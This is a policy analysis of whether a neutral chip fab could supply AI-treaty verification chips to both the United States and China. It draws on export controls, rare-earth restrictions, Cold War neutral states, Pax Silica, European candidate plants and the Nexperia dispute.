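A fab that loses its vendors can usually keep running until a part wears out, a chemical runs short, or a machine drifts so far out of adjustment that too many chips fail. After that, it can continue only if it has a spare or another machine that does the same job.

The effect of US export restrictions has depended heavily on a chipmaker's circumstances. BIS put Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory-chip maker preparing for mass production, on the Entity List in October 2018. American toolmakers withdrew their engineers, and the project stalled. SMIC, China's largest foundry, was added in December 2020 but has kept producing, partly because BIS continued to license supplies for its older lines. Fujian Jinhua was at the stage when a plant needs vendors most, and SMIC never lost all its support, so neither case is a reliable guide to what would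 happen to an established plant that was completely cut off.

A neutral fab on an old node would be easier to keep running because used machines are easier to find, independent firms can repair many of them, and the process no longer changes much. A reasonable guess is that an unprepared plant would last for months without vendor support, and one with duplicate machines, stored parts and staff who could do the vendors' work would last for a few years. The treaty members could test this before relying on the plant by having it run for a year without vendor visits.

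The members could also make many of the chips in advance. If a verification chip measures 25 square millimetres, a 200-millimetre wafer, the size that many older plants use, has room for nearly 1,200, of which perhaps 1,000 would work. Four million chips would then take about 4,000 wafers, less than a month's output for a plant that processes 5,000 wafers a month. Packaging and testing would take longer, and a guarantee processor would probably be much larger, but the members could store several years' supply of simple devices before any dispute began.

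With a stockpile that large, the treaty's inspectors could keep working for years after the plant was refused spare parts. But a design flaw discovered later could affect every chip in storage while the plant was unable to make replacements. Someone would also have to guard the stored chips against tampering.

### China's hold over materials

China's best-known material controls cover gallium and germanium, two metals used in some chips. In December 2024, China banned, in principle, exports of both to the United States, along with antimony and superhard materials. It later suspended that ban, and Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) says the suspension will last until 27 January 2027. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) notes that China still bans exports of dual-use items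 to American military users.

The ban targeted the United States, so it would not automatically apply to a neutral plant. Even if the plant lost its supply of gallium and germanium, it could keep operating, because an old silicon process for simple digital chips uses little or no gallium and can usually do without germanium.

Rare earths could be a bigger problem. These 17 metals are used in magnets, coatings and electronics, and China refines more than 90% of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). In April 2025 China began requiring licences to export seven of them, including yttrium, dysprosium and terbium, to any country, and it still does. Pillsbury's *China Suspends Export Controls* lists their alloys, oxides and magnets among the controlled items.

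The control on yttrium could affect the American etching machine in the example. Manufacturers commonly coat parts of an etching chamber with yttrium oxide because it resists the reactive gases inside, and these parts wear out. Dysprosium and terbium help magnets keep their strength at high temperatures, and magnets drive many of the motors in a fab's machines. A plant with no Chinese equipment could therefore still need Chinese materials for repairs.

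In October 2025 China also claimed control over some goods made abroad. *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) would require foreign exporters to get Chinese permission before shipping listed items between other countries if listed Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the items' value. A $2,000 motor assembly would reach that threshold with $2 worth of these rare earths. The notice also covers listed items that foreigners make with certain Chinese rare-earth technologies, even below that threshold. The American system similarly combines a content threshold with a technology rule.

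The listed items are magnets, parts that contain them, and sputtering targets, which are pieces of metal that a machine uses to coat wafers. Finished verification chips are not on the list, although a declaration form attached to the notice suggests that the controls also cover products containing listed materials. The clearest risk for a neutral fab is that China could block a Japanese or European company from sending it a replacement motor or sputtering target.

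The notice calls for case-by-case review of items used to develop or produce logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, and of items for AI research with potential military uses. A 65-nanometre security chip would fall outside the 14-nanometre rule, though China could still argue that the chip's AI purpose calls for review. The ordinary permit requirement for the listed items applies at any node size.

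China's October measures included its own version of the limits on US persons. It barred Chinese citizens and organisations from giving substantial help to foreign rare-earth mining, refining or magnet production without a licence, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *China Expands Export Control on Rare Earth Minerals and More*. If revived, this rule would slow other countries' efforts to replace Chinese supplies.

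### The position in December 2026

In November 2025, China and the United States suspended some of their harshest controls for a year. When the year ended, they extended most of those suspensions by only two months.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Next date |
|---|---|---|
| US 50% affiliates rule | Suspended | 10 January 2027 |
| China's October 2025 rules, including its claim over foreign-made goods | Suspended | 10 January 2027 |
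| China's April 2025 licences for seven rare earths | In force | No end date |
| China's ban on gallium and germanium exports to the United States | Suspended, except for military users and uses | 27 January 2027 |
| US rule on chips in overseas data centres | In force since 19 November 2026 | Comments close 19 January 2027 |
| MATCH Act | Not law, with congressional leaders trying to add it to the defence bill | Vote planned before the holiday recess |

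AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) presents the extension as part of talks on a lasting trade deal. The suspended rules could return quickly if those talks fail. Chambers (2026) advises companies to keep following the October rules in their compliance systems because China has not abolished them.

The affiliates rule would matter most to a jointly owned plant. It extends Entity List restrictions to any foreign company in which listed organisations together own at least 50%. If a listed Chinese chipmaker owned half of an international fab, the fab would face the same restrictions as its shareholder. China's Notice 61 similarly covers companies at least half owned by an organisation on a Chinese control list. Splitting ownership evenly between American and Chinese companies could expose the plant to both governments' restrictions, while ownership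 by a treaty organisation would avoid the problem.

The November 2026 rule is aimed at accelerators and would not restrict a simple verification chip. It requires a licence for advanced chips going into a data centre that provides significant computing power, equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators, to companies based in China or certain other countries. Existing data centres above that threshold have 90 days to get a licence. A neutral data centre like the one Harack and colleagues propose might fall under the rule if it used American accelerators to run tests for Chinese developers, although running an inspection is different from renting out computing power. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American-owned operations. The United States may therefore treat potential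 neutral hosts as smuggling risks.

Foreign-owned fabs in China have already lost some security of supply. Until the end of 2025, Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and TSMC of Taiwan had standing permission to bring American equipment into some of their Chinese plants. The United States replaced this with one-year licences. In November 2026 Reuters reported that the Commerce Department was reluctant to let SK Hynix install more American tools at its memory plant in Dalian (discussed in Lee, 2026, *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*). Officials feared that the tools would expand the plant's capacity or help it upgrade. SK Hynix did not get quick approval, even though it is from an allied country and planned to use revenue from Dalian to help pay for a $45 billion investment in New York. A neutral plant that needed annual licences would have less to offer the United States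 in return.

### Can any fab be neutral?

If neutrality means that no outside power can interrupt production, no existing fab is neutral. A plant that avoided US technology would probably have to rely heavily on Chinese tools, which would give China, instead of the United States, the power to stop it. China can also block finished products at the packaging stage, as its 2025 dispute over the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia showed.

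This standard is too strict to be useful. A plant can depend on suppliers in rival countries while its managers take orders from neither government, and its chips can be trustworthy even if a supplier might cut it off next year. The strict claim rules out a self-sufficient neutral fab, but a plant might still pass the independence condition and partly meet the supply condition with stored chips and parts.

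Shared dependence could arguably help. If both powers could halt the plant, each might hold back for fear of losing evidence about the other's data centres. A government that refused supplies would also reveal that it no longer wanted the treaty to work. By this reasoning, China would tolerate American tools because the plant also needed Chinese materials.

If two governments each hold a veto, either can stop the plant. The real chances of a stoppage are unknown, but suppose that a government with a veto has a 5% chance of using it in any year. With one such government, the chance of at least one stoppage over ten years is about 40%. With two acting independently, it is 64%. To bring the risk back to about 40%, each veto would have to deter the other government enough to halve its annual chance, to about 2.5%.

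The two vetoes are also unequal. A plant continually uses software, specialised parts and expertise from American vendors, and BIS can interrupt that supply without notice. The plant could stockpile enough yttrium-coated parts and magnets to last for years, which would protect it from a Chinese cutoff but not an American one. Stockpiling would therefore increase the imbalance, even though it is a sensible precaution against shortages. The balance may shift anyway, since China is developing its own chipmaking tools and the United States is organising allies through Pax Silica, a coalition meant to secure technology supply chains.

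Equal power to halt production is a weak safeguard for a neutral fab, though it is better than one side holding that power alone. A stock of finished chips offers more protection. If inspectors from both sides approved a large stock and stored it under joint seal in several countries, neither government could gain much by stopping the plant for a few months. The remaining danger would be a halt that outlasted the stock or began just after someone found a flaw in the stored chips.

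## How do neutral states behave under pressure over technology?

The government that hosts a neutral fab could block chip shipments to one side, and the United States or China could press it to do so. Neutral governments have often given way to such pressure. During the Cold War, Austria, Finland, Ireland, Sweden and Switzerland all helped the United States keep technology from the Soviet bloc, mostly through informal arrangements that they could deny in public. Since 2022, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) have each met some Western demands over Russia and refused others. The United States is now pressing its partners to choose between American and Chinese AI coalitions, but Kazakhstan has so far stayed in both.

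### Neutral, non-aligned and hedging states

Neutrality is a status under international law, and its main rules, which apply during wars between states, come from the Hague Conventions of 1907. A neutral government must not join the fighting, give weapons to either side or let their armies cross its territory. It may let private companies sell arms, but any restrictions on those sales must apply equally to both sides. Switzerland and Austria are permanently neutral, which means they have promised to stay neutral in any future war and so cannot join a military alliance in peacetime.

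Non-alignment is a policy of staying out of military alliances, and a government can drop it without breaking a treaty. Sweden was non-aligned throughout the Cold War and joined NATO in 2024. A hedging state keeps useful ties with rival powers without fully committing to either. It may join organisations led by each, as Kazakhstan has done.

None of these positions obliges a country to sell technology to both sides in peacetime. The law of neutrality would not require a Swiss fab to keep supplying China, because the United States and China are not at war. International law did not restrict neutral countries' trade during the Cold War, which was not formally a war either (Jensen-Eriksen 2019, *No room for neutrality?*). Neutral governments in the 1950s therefore had to decide for themselves what neutrality meant for exports, and the United States had a great deal of influence over their decisions.

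### Switzerland and Sweden outside the Western embargo

In 1949 and 1950 the United States and its European allies set up a secret organisation in Paris to agree which strategic goods they would not sell to communist countries. It became known as CoCom, after its Coordinating Committee. Switzerland and Sweden refused to join because they thought membership was incompatible with their neutrality. But both could make many of the embargoed goods, and Czechoslovakia was soon trying to buy through them what CoCom members would no longer sell. CoCom's European members also objected to giving up sales that a neutral competitor could take over.

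Switzerland first offered to control re-exports and to keep its own strategic exports to the Soviet bloc at a "normal" level, roughly that of 1949–50. This satisfied Britain and France but not the United States, which blocked many Swiss attempts to buy essential American goods. In a telegram of 3 July 1951, the US negotiator Harold Linder called the Swiss idea of normal trade "wholly unacceptable". He was prepared to demand a complete embargo on the most sensitive goods. The next day he reported that the Swiss denied ever having officially received the original list of those goods.

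On 23 July Linder and the Swiss negotiator, Jean Hotz, reached an oral understanding that Switzerland would further cut exports of many strategic goods, to an "essential" level. Its restrictions remained slightly looser than CoCom's. The historian Sacha Zala told SWI (2024), the international service of Swiss public broadcasting, that Switzerland avoided a formal treaty to preserve its neutrality on paper. Apart from machinery, Swiss exports suffered little because trade with the East was already small. The government ended the understanding in 1954, after CoCom relaxed its own rules, but continued to restrict some exports.

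Sweden made a similar bargain. In October 1950 it agreed to stop re-exports of Western strategic goods to the Soviet Union. The United States also wanted limits on exports of Swedish-made goods, and delayed sales of materials that Swedish industry needed. In June 1951 Dag Hammarskjöld, then a Swedish state secretary and later head of the United Nations, gave the US ambassador unofficial assurances that Sweden would avoid such exports where possible.

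How Sweden kept this promise is a warning to anyone designing a treaty that relies on a neutral supplier. According to Jensen-Eriksen, Swedish companies had to refuse orders for goods on the CoCom lists unless the government approved them. When the government rejected an order, it told the company to hide the reason by claiming that it lacked capacity or raw materials. Polish buyers who could not get ball bearings from Sweden bought them from NATO countries instead. Because Sweden was outside CoCom, it had to keep proving to the Americans that they could trust it, and it sometimes applied the embargo more strictly than members did.

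The Datasaab affair strained the informal arrangement. In the 1970s the Swedish company Stansaab, which later became part of Datasaab, sold the Soviet Union an air traffic control system that used American technology. The United States accused the company of delivering more than its export licences allowed, and it eventually paid a fine. *Datasaabaffären och amerikansk exportkontrollpolitik*, a 2024 thesis from Lund University, stresses how much private firms controlled the development and spread of high technology. A government's promise about exports therefore depended on how its companies behaved. In November 1981 the Swedish business weekly *Veckans Affärer* accused the Swedish government itself of breaking a technology pact with the United States, according to a press digest in the CIA's archives.

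The Reagan administration meanwhile sought stronger penalties. It wanted the power to shut foreign companies out of the American market if they broke US export rules, *Europe Chafes At U.S. Moves To Curb Exports* reported in 1984. Sweden had already shown that it would act against shipments crossing its territory. In December 1983 it stopped a consignment of computers bound for the Soviet Union, according to The New York Times' *Sweden Bars Computers On Way to Soviet* (1983).

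### Austria and its chip plant

Austria's case is the closest precedent for a neutral fab, because the United States used a chip plant there as leverage. In the early 1980s the Austrian state steel company VOEST and an American chipmaker, American Microsystems, formed a joint venture to make chips at Unterpremstätten, near Graz. The plant needed American export licences at a time when Pentagon officials were publicly accusing Austria of letting Western technology leak to the Warsaw Pact. *Austria* (Rathkolb 2006), a history of Austrian trade with the East, describes how the Commerce Department held back licences for Austria and attached strict conditions to those for the plant.

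In September 1984 Chancellor Fred Sinowatz rejected demands for a ban on exports of Austrian-made technology. Austria then changed its foreign trade law to monitor imports of goods on the CoCom lists, but refused to adopt the lists formally. The Americans avoided appearing to dictate the law, partly because the Austrian press was already debating the matter.

The pressure continued after the concession. In April 1987 President Reagan told the Austrian ambassador that the volume of goods passing through Austria made it a target for smugglers. According to his briefing notes, Austrian officials had already "bent the rules" to help the United States stop some shipments. That July, Austria agreed to change the law again and control goods in transit. The two sides set out the details in an unsigned 12-page memorandum. In 1988 Austria extended its controls to its own high-technology exports and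 made a CoCom list official for the first time.

Sinowatz's refusal had lasted less than four years. Austria kept its plant and stayed out of CoCom, and it probably lost little trade, since Stankovsky (1990), in *Austria and COCOM*, found that it sold relatively little technology to the East by international standards. The sequence of events is more worrying for a neutral fab than the lost trade. The United States supplied a plant it had reason to distrust, then used the licences to obtain changes in Austrian law that applied far beyond the plant.

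### Sanctions on Russia since 2022

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the Swiss government at first planned only to stop people from using Switzerland to evade the European Union's sanctions. Four days later, under pressure from the EU, the United States and its own public, it adopted the sanctions. Swiss law allows the government to copy sanctions imposed by the country's main trading partners, and Swiss banks and exporters depend heavily on those partners. The government said that military neutrality was unaffected, but in August 2022 Russia refused to let Switzerland represent Ukraine's interests in Moscow, saying Switzerland was no longer neutral.

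Switzerland was much firmer about weapons. Countries that buy Swiss arms usually promise not to pass them on without permission. Germany asked to send Ukraine about 12,000 rounds of Swiss-made ammunition for anti-aircraft tanks, and Denmark asked to send armoured vehicles. Switzerland refused both requests, citing its law on war materiel and its duty to treat both sides equally. It also declined to join a G7 task force to trace Russian assets, although the G7 countries' ambassadors wrote to the government urging it to join.

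The Swiss government had discretion over sanctions and used it in favour of its main trading partners. On arms, a statute restricted what it could approve, and it resisted the same partners for years. A host country's duty to supply both sides would therefore be more reliable if its own law left ministers little choice. Even so, a parliament can change such a law once it loses political support. The German company Rheinmetall responded to the Swiss refusal by setting up a production line for the ammunition in Germany, and in December 2025, with Swiss arms makers losing customers, the Swiss parliament voted to loosen the re-export rules for a group of mostly Western countries.

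A neutral host can also halt supplies when no foreign government has demanded it. In 2020 Switzerland blocked exports by Crypto International, a Swedish-owned successor to Crypto AG, while it investigated Crypto AG's links to American intelligence. *Swiss-Swedish Diplomatic Row Over Crypto AG* (Schneier, 2020) quotes a report that the blocked goods may have included security upgrades that Swedish state agencies needed. Sweden's foreign minister cancelled a meeting with her Swiss counterpart over the export block. A scandal at a verification-chip plant could similarly lead the host to stop deliveries to governments that had done nothing wrong.

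The UAE never adopted Western sanctions on Russia, and its trade with Russia grew after the invasion. In 2023, American, British and EU officials visited to ask for tighter controls on re-exports of chips and other parts that Russia could use in weapons. The US Treasury publicly called the UAE a "country of focus", and the United States sanctioned individual Emirati companies. In December 2023, President Biden authorised penalties against foreign banks that helped finance Russia's war industry.

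Emirati banks became more cautious about payments from Russia, and the central bank closed the local branch of a Russian bank that the United States and Britain had sanctioned. The Emirati government still kept flights to Russia open, accepted Russian investment and mediated prisoner exchanges between Russia and Ukraine. Turkey and Kazakhstan also made some concessions. Turkey stopped the transit of sanctioned goods to Russia and Kazakhstan tracked shipments online, but neither imposed sanctions of its own.

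Threats against banks are particularly relevant to a neutral fab because the United States would not have to persuade the host government to stop the plant if it could frighten the bank that pays the plant's suppliers.

### Pax Silica and the demand to choose

Pax Silica is a US-led initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Seven countries launched it in December 2025: the United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. Qatar and the UAE joined in January 2026 (Hudson Institute, 2026). Ten more countries joined in June (MLex, *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration*, 2026), and the European Commission signed for the EU (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). By August the declaration had 25 signatories (ITIF, *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution*, 2026).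 A separate AI Opportunity Statement, which promotes wider access to AI and fewer restrictions on its development, had 35 signatories.

The declaration is not binding. Members get access to joint investment projects, and the United States encourages them to coordinate their export controls. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, criticised the initiative for unclear membership criteria and vague commitments, and argued that it favoured political alignment over industrial strength. CEPA also pointed out that the United States was asking partners to coordinate controls while letting Nvidia sell H200 accelerators to China in return for a 25% fee.

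China has its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which will have its headquarters in Shanghai. Kazakhstan and 28 other governments signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, three weeks after Kazakhstan had signed the Pax Silica declaration.

On 14 August Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter telling the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement that they could not also belong to a competing framework. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose*, quotes its central line: "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." The draft did not name China. *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a country that chose the competing framework would lose access to the members' investment projects. An American official argued that a country could hardly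 be a trusted partner in one technology ecosystem while joining a Chinese initiative designed to promote a rival one. China replied that forcing countries to take sides would hold back progress and serve nobody (ChinaTechNews, *US Issues Ultimatum to Countries in AI Race*, 2026).

It is unclear whether the State Department ever sent the letter. Reuters could not establish when it would go out or whether the wording would change, and the department would not comment on a leaked document. The message seems to have reached Kazakhstan anyway. In September, RFE/RL's *In US-China AI Race, Kazakhstan Faces Pressure To Pick A Side* reported that Washington was signalling that dual membership might not be possible. *Pax Silica или WAICO*, from RFE/RL's Central Asian service, Azattyq Asia, mentioned reports that Kazakhstan had been asked to choose.

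On 22 October Kazakhstan still belonged to both Pax Silica and WAICO, and was the only country in both, according to RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*. Its large reserves of minerals that chipmakers need give it bargaining power, but its reliance on foreign technology makes it vulnerable. Its two national supercomputers use Nvidia H200 chips, and the first was delayed while Kazakhstan waited for an American export licence. A planned data centre complex at Ekibastuz is supposed to hold 100,000 accelerators from Nvidia. China provides other parts of the country's AI infrastructure.

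Kazakhstan's double membership shows that a hedging state can ignore a general warning for at least a few months. It provides little evidence of what would happen if Washington made the Ekibastuz licences conditional on leaving WAICO, which would be closer to what Austria faced.

The United States has meanwhile strengthened ties with some partners. On 15 November, three days before the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen (18–19 November; Vigil Consilium, *Global weekly brief*, 2026), it signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the UAE. The declaration aims partly to prevent unauthorised transfers of sensitive technology (Combs, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, 2026). The signatories proposed five working groups, including one on technology security, but left open how they would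 carry out their commitments (Bureaucracy Times, *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026). Kazakhstan did not sign, but neither did most other Pax Silica members, so its absence may not have been a punishment.

The San Francisco Declaration imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026), and would not stop a fab in Singapore or India from supplying China. But it would make the fab harder for China to accept. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, called the signatories an "exclusive small circle" that was blockading the AI supply chain.

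### What states give up and what they keep

| State | Demand | Threat | Response | What it kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland, 1951 | Cut strategic exports to the Soviet bloc | Loss of essential American goods | Oral agreement to cut them | No treaty, slightly looser limits |
| Sweden, 1950–51 | Stop re-exports and limit its own sales | Delayed supplies of materials | Unofficial assurances | Formal non-alignment |
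| Austria, 1982–88 | Control re-exports, transit and its own technology | Withheld licences, including for a chip plant | Partial law, then a CoCom list | The plant, and no CoCom membership |
| Switzerland, since 2022 | Adopt sanctions and release arms for Ukraine | Damage to ties with its main markets | Adopted sanctions, refused on arms | Control over re-exports of its arms |
| UAE, since 2022 | Stop re-exports to Russia | Sanctions on companies and banks | Tighter checks | Most of its business with Russia |
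| Kazakhstan, 2026 | Choose between two AI frameworks | Exclusion from joint projects | No public choice by late October | Both memberships |

Neutral governments defended the appearance of independence more stubbornly than independence itself. The United States mostly accepted this, because it cared more about what neutral countries exported than about which agreements they signed. Both sides therefore preferred quiet arrangements. This is a problem for a verification treaty, because China would not be able to tell whether a production problem or a request from Washington had delayed a shipment.

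A host today may not give way as easily as the European neutrals did during the Cold War. Those neutrals were Western democracies that traded mainly with the West, and many of their officials and business leaders wanted to help contain the Soviet Union. Jensen-Eriksen also emphasises America's exceptional economic strength in the 1950s. China is a far more important trading partner than the Soviet Union was, and it is the largest trading partner of some possible hosts, including Singapore and Malaysia. A government that refused to ship verification chips to China would risk Chinese retaliation as well as a quarrel over the treaty.

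The cases also concern ordinary trade in which only one power wanted the neutral country to restrict its exports. No state in the table was supplying something that both powers had asked it to make.

### Would a joint request make the host firmer?

A request from both powers would give the host a better reason to refuse later pressure from one of them. If the United States had signed a treaty stating that the plant must supply China, the host could answer an American demand to stop supplying it by citing the treaty. Switzerland and Sweden had no comparable document in 1951. The host would also lose its status, and probably a good deal of money, if either side stopped trusting the plant.

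Finland's experience offers some support for this. It bordered the Soviet Union, and communist countries bought a fifth to a quarter of its exports in the early Cold War, while its industry depended on Western supplies and technology. Finland secretly helped the Americans prevent re-exports of Western goods, but refused to stop selling its own tankers and copper to the Soviet Union. CoCom's members held back from harsher measures partly because they feared pushing Finland towards the Soviet bloc. Exposure to both powers gave Finland more room to refuse than Sweden had.

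Austria's experience is less encouraging. Its neutrality was part of the settlement that ended the four-power occupation in 1955, so the Soviet Union and the Western powers all had an interest in it. By February 1956 its foreign minister was advising the cabinet to observe the Western embargo, because Austria might otherwise face an embargo itself. The International Atomic Energy Agency moved to Vienna the following year with the agreement of both superpowers, but hosting it did not keep Austria from adopting the CoCom list three decades later. The American demands Rathkolb describes concerned Austrian trade, not the agency, so a host might still protect a shared institution while giving way on nearly everything else.

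The treaty would protect the host least once one power no longer wanted the plant to supply the other, which is when the host would need protection most. A threat to the host's banks or its access to AI chips could then outweigh the value of the plant. A joint request would probably make a host more willing to reject an open demand to cut off one side, but would help less reliably against a long campaign of delayed licences and private warnings.

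Having several host countries might help them resist pressure. The Cold War neutrals mostly negotiated with Washington one at a time, and Sweden even told CoCom about its strategic exports to Finland. Neutral and non-aligned states had more influence when they worked together in the talks that led to the 1975 Helsinki agreement on European security. Two or three countries that each made part of the chip supply could agree to respond together if any of them came under pressure.

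The treaty could also make it harder for the host to hide that it was giving in to pressure. If resident observers from both sides could see the plant's orders, output and shipping records, the host could not credibly claim a shortage of capacity while finished chips sat in the warehouse.

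## Could a European plant serve both sides?

Europe has several working plants that could make simple verification chips, some of them in non-NATO countries. The main difficulty is political. Most European governments are American allies, and in 2025 a Dutch intervention at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker, led to a Chinese export ban that disrupted factories in Europe, North America and Japan. China would have good reasons to refuse a European plant, and choosing Austria or Switzerland over Germany would remove only some of them.

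### The plants and research lines

In the table, "foreign-owned" means that the controlling owner comes from outside the host country.

| Plant | Owner | Foreign-owned? | Host in NATO? | Nodes and wafer size | Main customers and defence ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalFoundries, Dresden, Germany | US company, mostly held by Abu Dhabi's Mubadala fund | Yes | Yes | 55 to 22 nm, 300 mm | Car, phone and industrial firms; its US plants supply the Pentagon |
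| ESMC, Dresden, Germany | TSMC 70%; Bosch, Infineon and NXP 10% each | Yes | Yes | 28 to 12 nm, 300 mm, with production due in late 2027 | European car and industrial firms; TSMC chips go into US weapons |
| X-FAB, Germany and France | Listed Belgian company | Yes | Yes | 1,000 to 110 nm, mostly 200 mm | Car, industrial and medical firms; no major public defence role |
| STMicroelectronics, France and Italy | Listed company; the French and Italian states hold over a quarter | Partly | Yes | 28 nm and older, 200 and 300 mm | Car, phone and smart-card firms; some space and defence work |
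| Infineon, Villach, Austria | Listed German company | Yes | No | Mainly power chips, 200 and 300 mm | Car and energy firms; a US subsidiary sells defence parts |
| ams Osram, Premstätten, Austria | Listed Austrian company | No | No | 350 and 180 nm, 200 mm | Makers of phones, cars and medical devices; few defence ties |
| EM Microelectronic, Marin, Switzerland | Swatch Group | No | No | About 180 nm, 200 mm | Makers of watches and ID tags; few defence ties |
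| IHP, Frankfurt (Oder), Germany | Public research institute | No | Yes | 250 and 130 nm, 200 mm | Researchers and small firms; radar and space work |
| imec, Leuven, Belgium | Non-profit with Flemish government funding | No | Yes | Research below 2 nm, 200 and 300 mm | TSMC, Intel, Samsung and ASML |
| CEA-Leti, Grenoble, France | French Atomic Energy Commission | No | Yes | Research on low-power logic, 200 and 300 mm | European chip firms; its parent designs French nuclear warheads |

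The two big Dresden foundries are the most capable and probably the hardest for China to accept. GlobalFoundries is an American company, so the US government has power over its managers as well as its tools. With ESMC, China would rely on a Taiwanese company that stopped making chips for Huawei in 2020 because of US rules. CEPA puts the state aid for ESMC at around €5 billion, which suggests what a new plant like it would cost a treaty's members.

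Europe has few candidate plants outside NATO. Infineon's plant at Villach mostly makes chips that switch electric current, using a different process from the one for logic chips. EM Microelectronic's production line in Switzerland is small. The best candidate is ams Osram's plant at Premstätten, which grew out of the joint venture whose licences the US government held back in the 1980s.

Its 180-nanometre process would make the chips bigger. The area of digital circuitry grows roughly with the square of the node length, so a simple device that needs 25 square millimetres at 65 nanometres would need about 100 at 130 nanometres and 190 at 180. A 200-millimetre wafer would hold perhaps 230 working chips at 130 nanometres or 110 at 180, instead of 1,000 at 65. Four million chips would then take about 17,000 wafers at 130 nanometres or 36,000 at 180. A line that processes 5,000 wafers a month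 would need three and a half months at 130 nanometres or just over seven at 180, and somewhat longer in practice, because big chips are more likely to contain a defect. This is manageable for a logger, but a guarantee processor would be far too large and slow.

Research lines are a poor fit for this volume. They change their processes often and admit many visiting engineers, whereas a treaty plant should keep its process fixed and admit as few visitors as possible.

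Packaging is a weak point for nearly all these companies, since European chipmakers send much of their output to Asia to be packaged. STMicroelectronics has a packaging and test plant in Malta, which is neutral and in the EU, but a treaty would probably need its own secured packaging line beside the fab, as Nexperia's experience shows.

### The Nexperia dispute

Nexperia makes cheap transistors, diodes and simple logic chips, mostly for cars. It was once part of the Dutch company Philips, and the Chinese company Wingtech bought it in 2018. Its headquarters are in Nijmegen, and it makes wafers in Hamburg and near Manchester. Before the dispute, most of those wafers still had to go to a factory in Dongguan, in southern China, where workers cut and packaged them into usable chips.

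Western governments had worried about Nexperia's ownership for years. In 2022 Britain made the company give up control of Newport Wafer Fab, the country's largest chip plant. In December 2024 the United States put Wingtech on the Entity List. American officials then told Dutch officials that Nexperia's Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was a problem, according to meeting minutes that a Dutch court later cited. According to the minutes, the company would almost certainly have to replace him to qualify for an exemption (Carter, 2025, *Chipmaker Nexperia says banned from exporting from China*).

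On 29 September 2025 the United States issued its affiliates rule, which took effect immediately (*BIS Significantly Expands Application of Export Control Restricted Party Lists*, by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, 2025). The rule extended the restrictions on Wingtech to Nexperia.

The next day the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had used before. The order let him block or reverse company decisions that might harm Nexperia's future as a European business, according to the government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025). It also prohibited changes to the company's assets, intellectual property, activities or staff for a year, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). Ordinary production could continue. The government accused Zhang of improperly transferring assets, money and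 technology to a foreign entity.

A day later, members of Nexperia's board brought a separate case before the Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which hears disputes about how companies are run. That same day, the court suspended Zhang, appointed an independent director and put the shares into administration, according to the law firm CMS. The court said in its judgment that Zhang had made Nexperia order up to $200 million of wafers from a Shanghai company he controlled, when it needed only $70–80 million worth. It said he had also given payment powers to people with no financial experience.

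China retaliated on 4 October, before the Dutch government had announced its order. The commerce ministry banned Nexperia's Chinese unit and its subcontractors from exporting certain finished parts and sub-assemblies. On 26 October the Dutch headquarters stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, according to CCPIT (2025), a Chinese trade-promotion body.

Carmakers were short of chips within weeks. Honda shut its plant in Mexico on 28 October and halved output in Canada, Transport Topics reported, and a European industry group warned that its members might have to stop production within days. The shortage disrupted three factories at the car-parts maker Bosch. DIGITIMES reported that about 2,500 of the 3,300 staff at one of them, in Portugal, had their hours changed or went on unpaid leave. Honda later cut its annual sales forecast by 280,000 cars, which Bloomberg's *Honda Cuts Outlook on Global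 Chip Shortage, Gloomy EV Demand* (2025) attributed to the chip shortage and weak demand in Asia.

A trade deal between the United States and China made it possible to resolve the dispute. Both countries told the Dutch about the deal, according to the Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act (Wbg), 6th of November 2025* (2025). China then let exports resume through exemptions for individual companies. One chief executive told Reuters that his firm had received an exemption, as Just Auto reported. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, 50 days after issuing it, and called China's measures "a show of goodwill" in the Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025).

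### A company in two halves

The company stayed divided after exports resumed. The Chinese unit began to operate independently and said it had enough Chinese wafers for all of 2026, according to Techzine's *Nexperia live blog*. In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered a full investigation and kept Zhang suspended. It found signs that he had changed the company's strategy without consulting colleagues, under the threat of sanctions. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* says that the minister's order played no role in the decision.

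Wingtech went to court in China, where a Dongguan court froze about 2.14 billion yuan of assets belonging to Nexperia and a related company, along with Nexperia's stakes in four Chinese subsidiaries, according to Global Times' *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (2026). Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026) reported that by early November Nexperia was suing Wingtech, Zhang and its own Chinese unit in the Netherlands for an estimated $2 billion. Nexperia had also won an injunction protecting its intellectual property in the EU.

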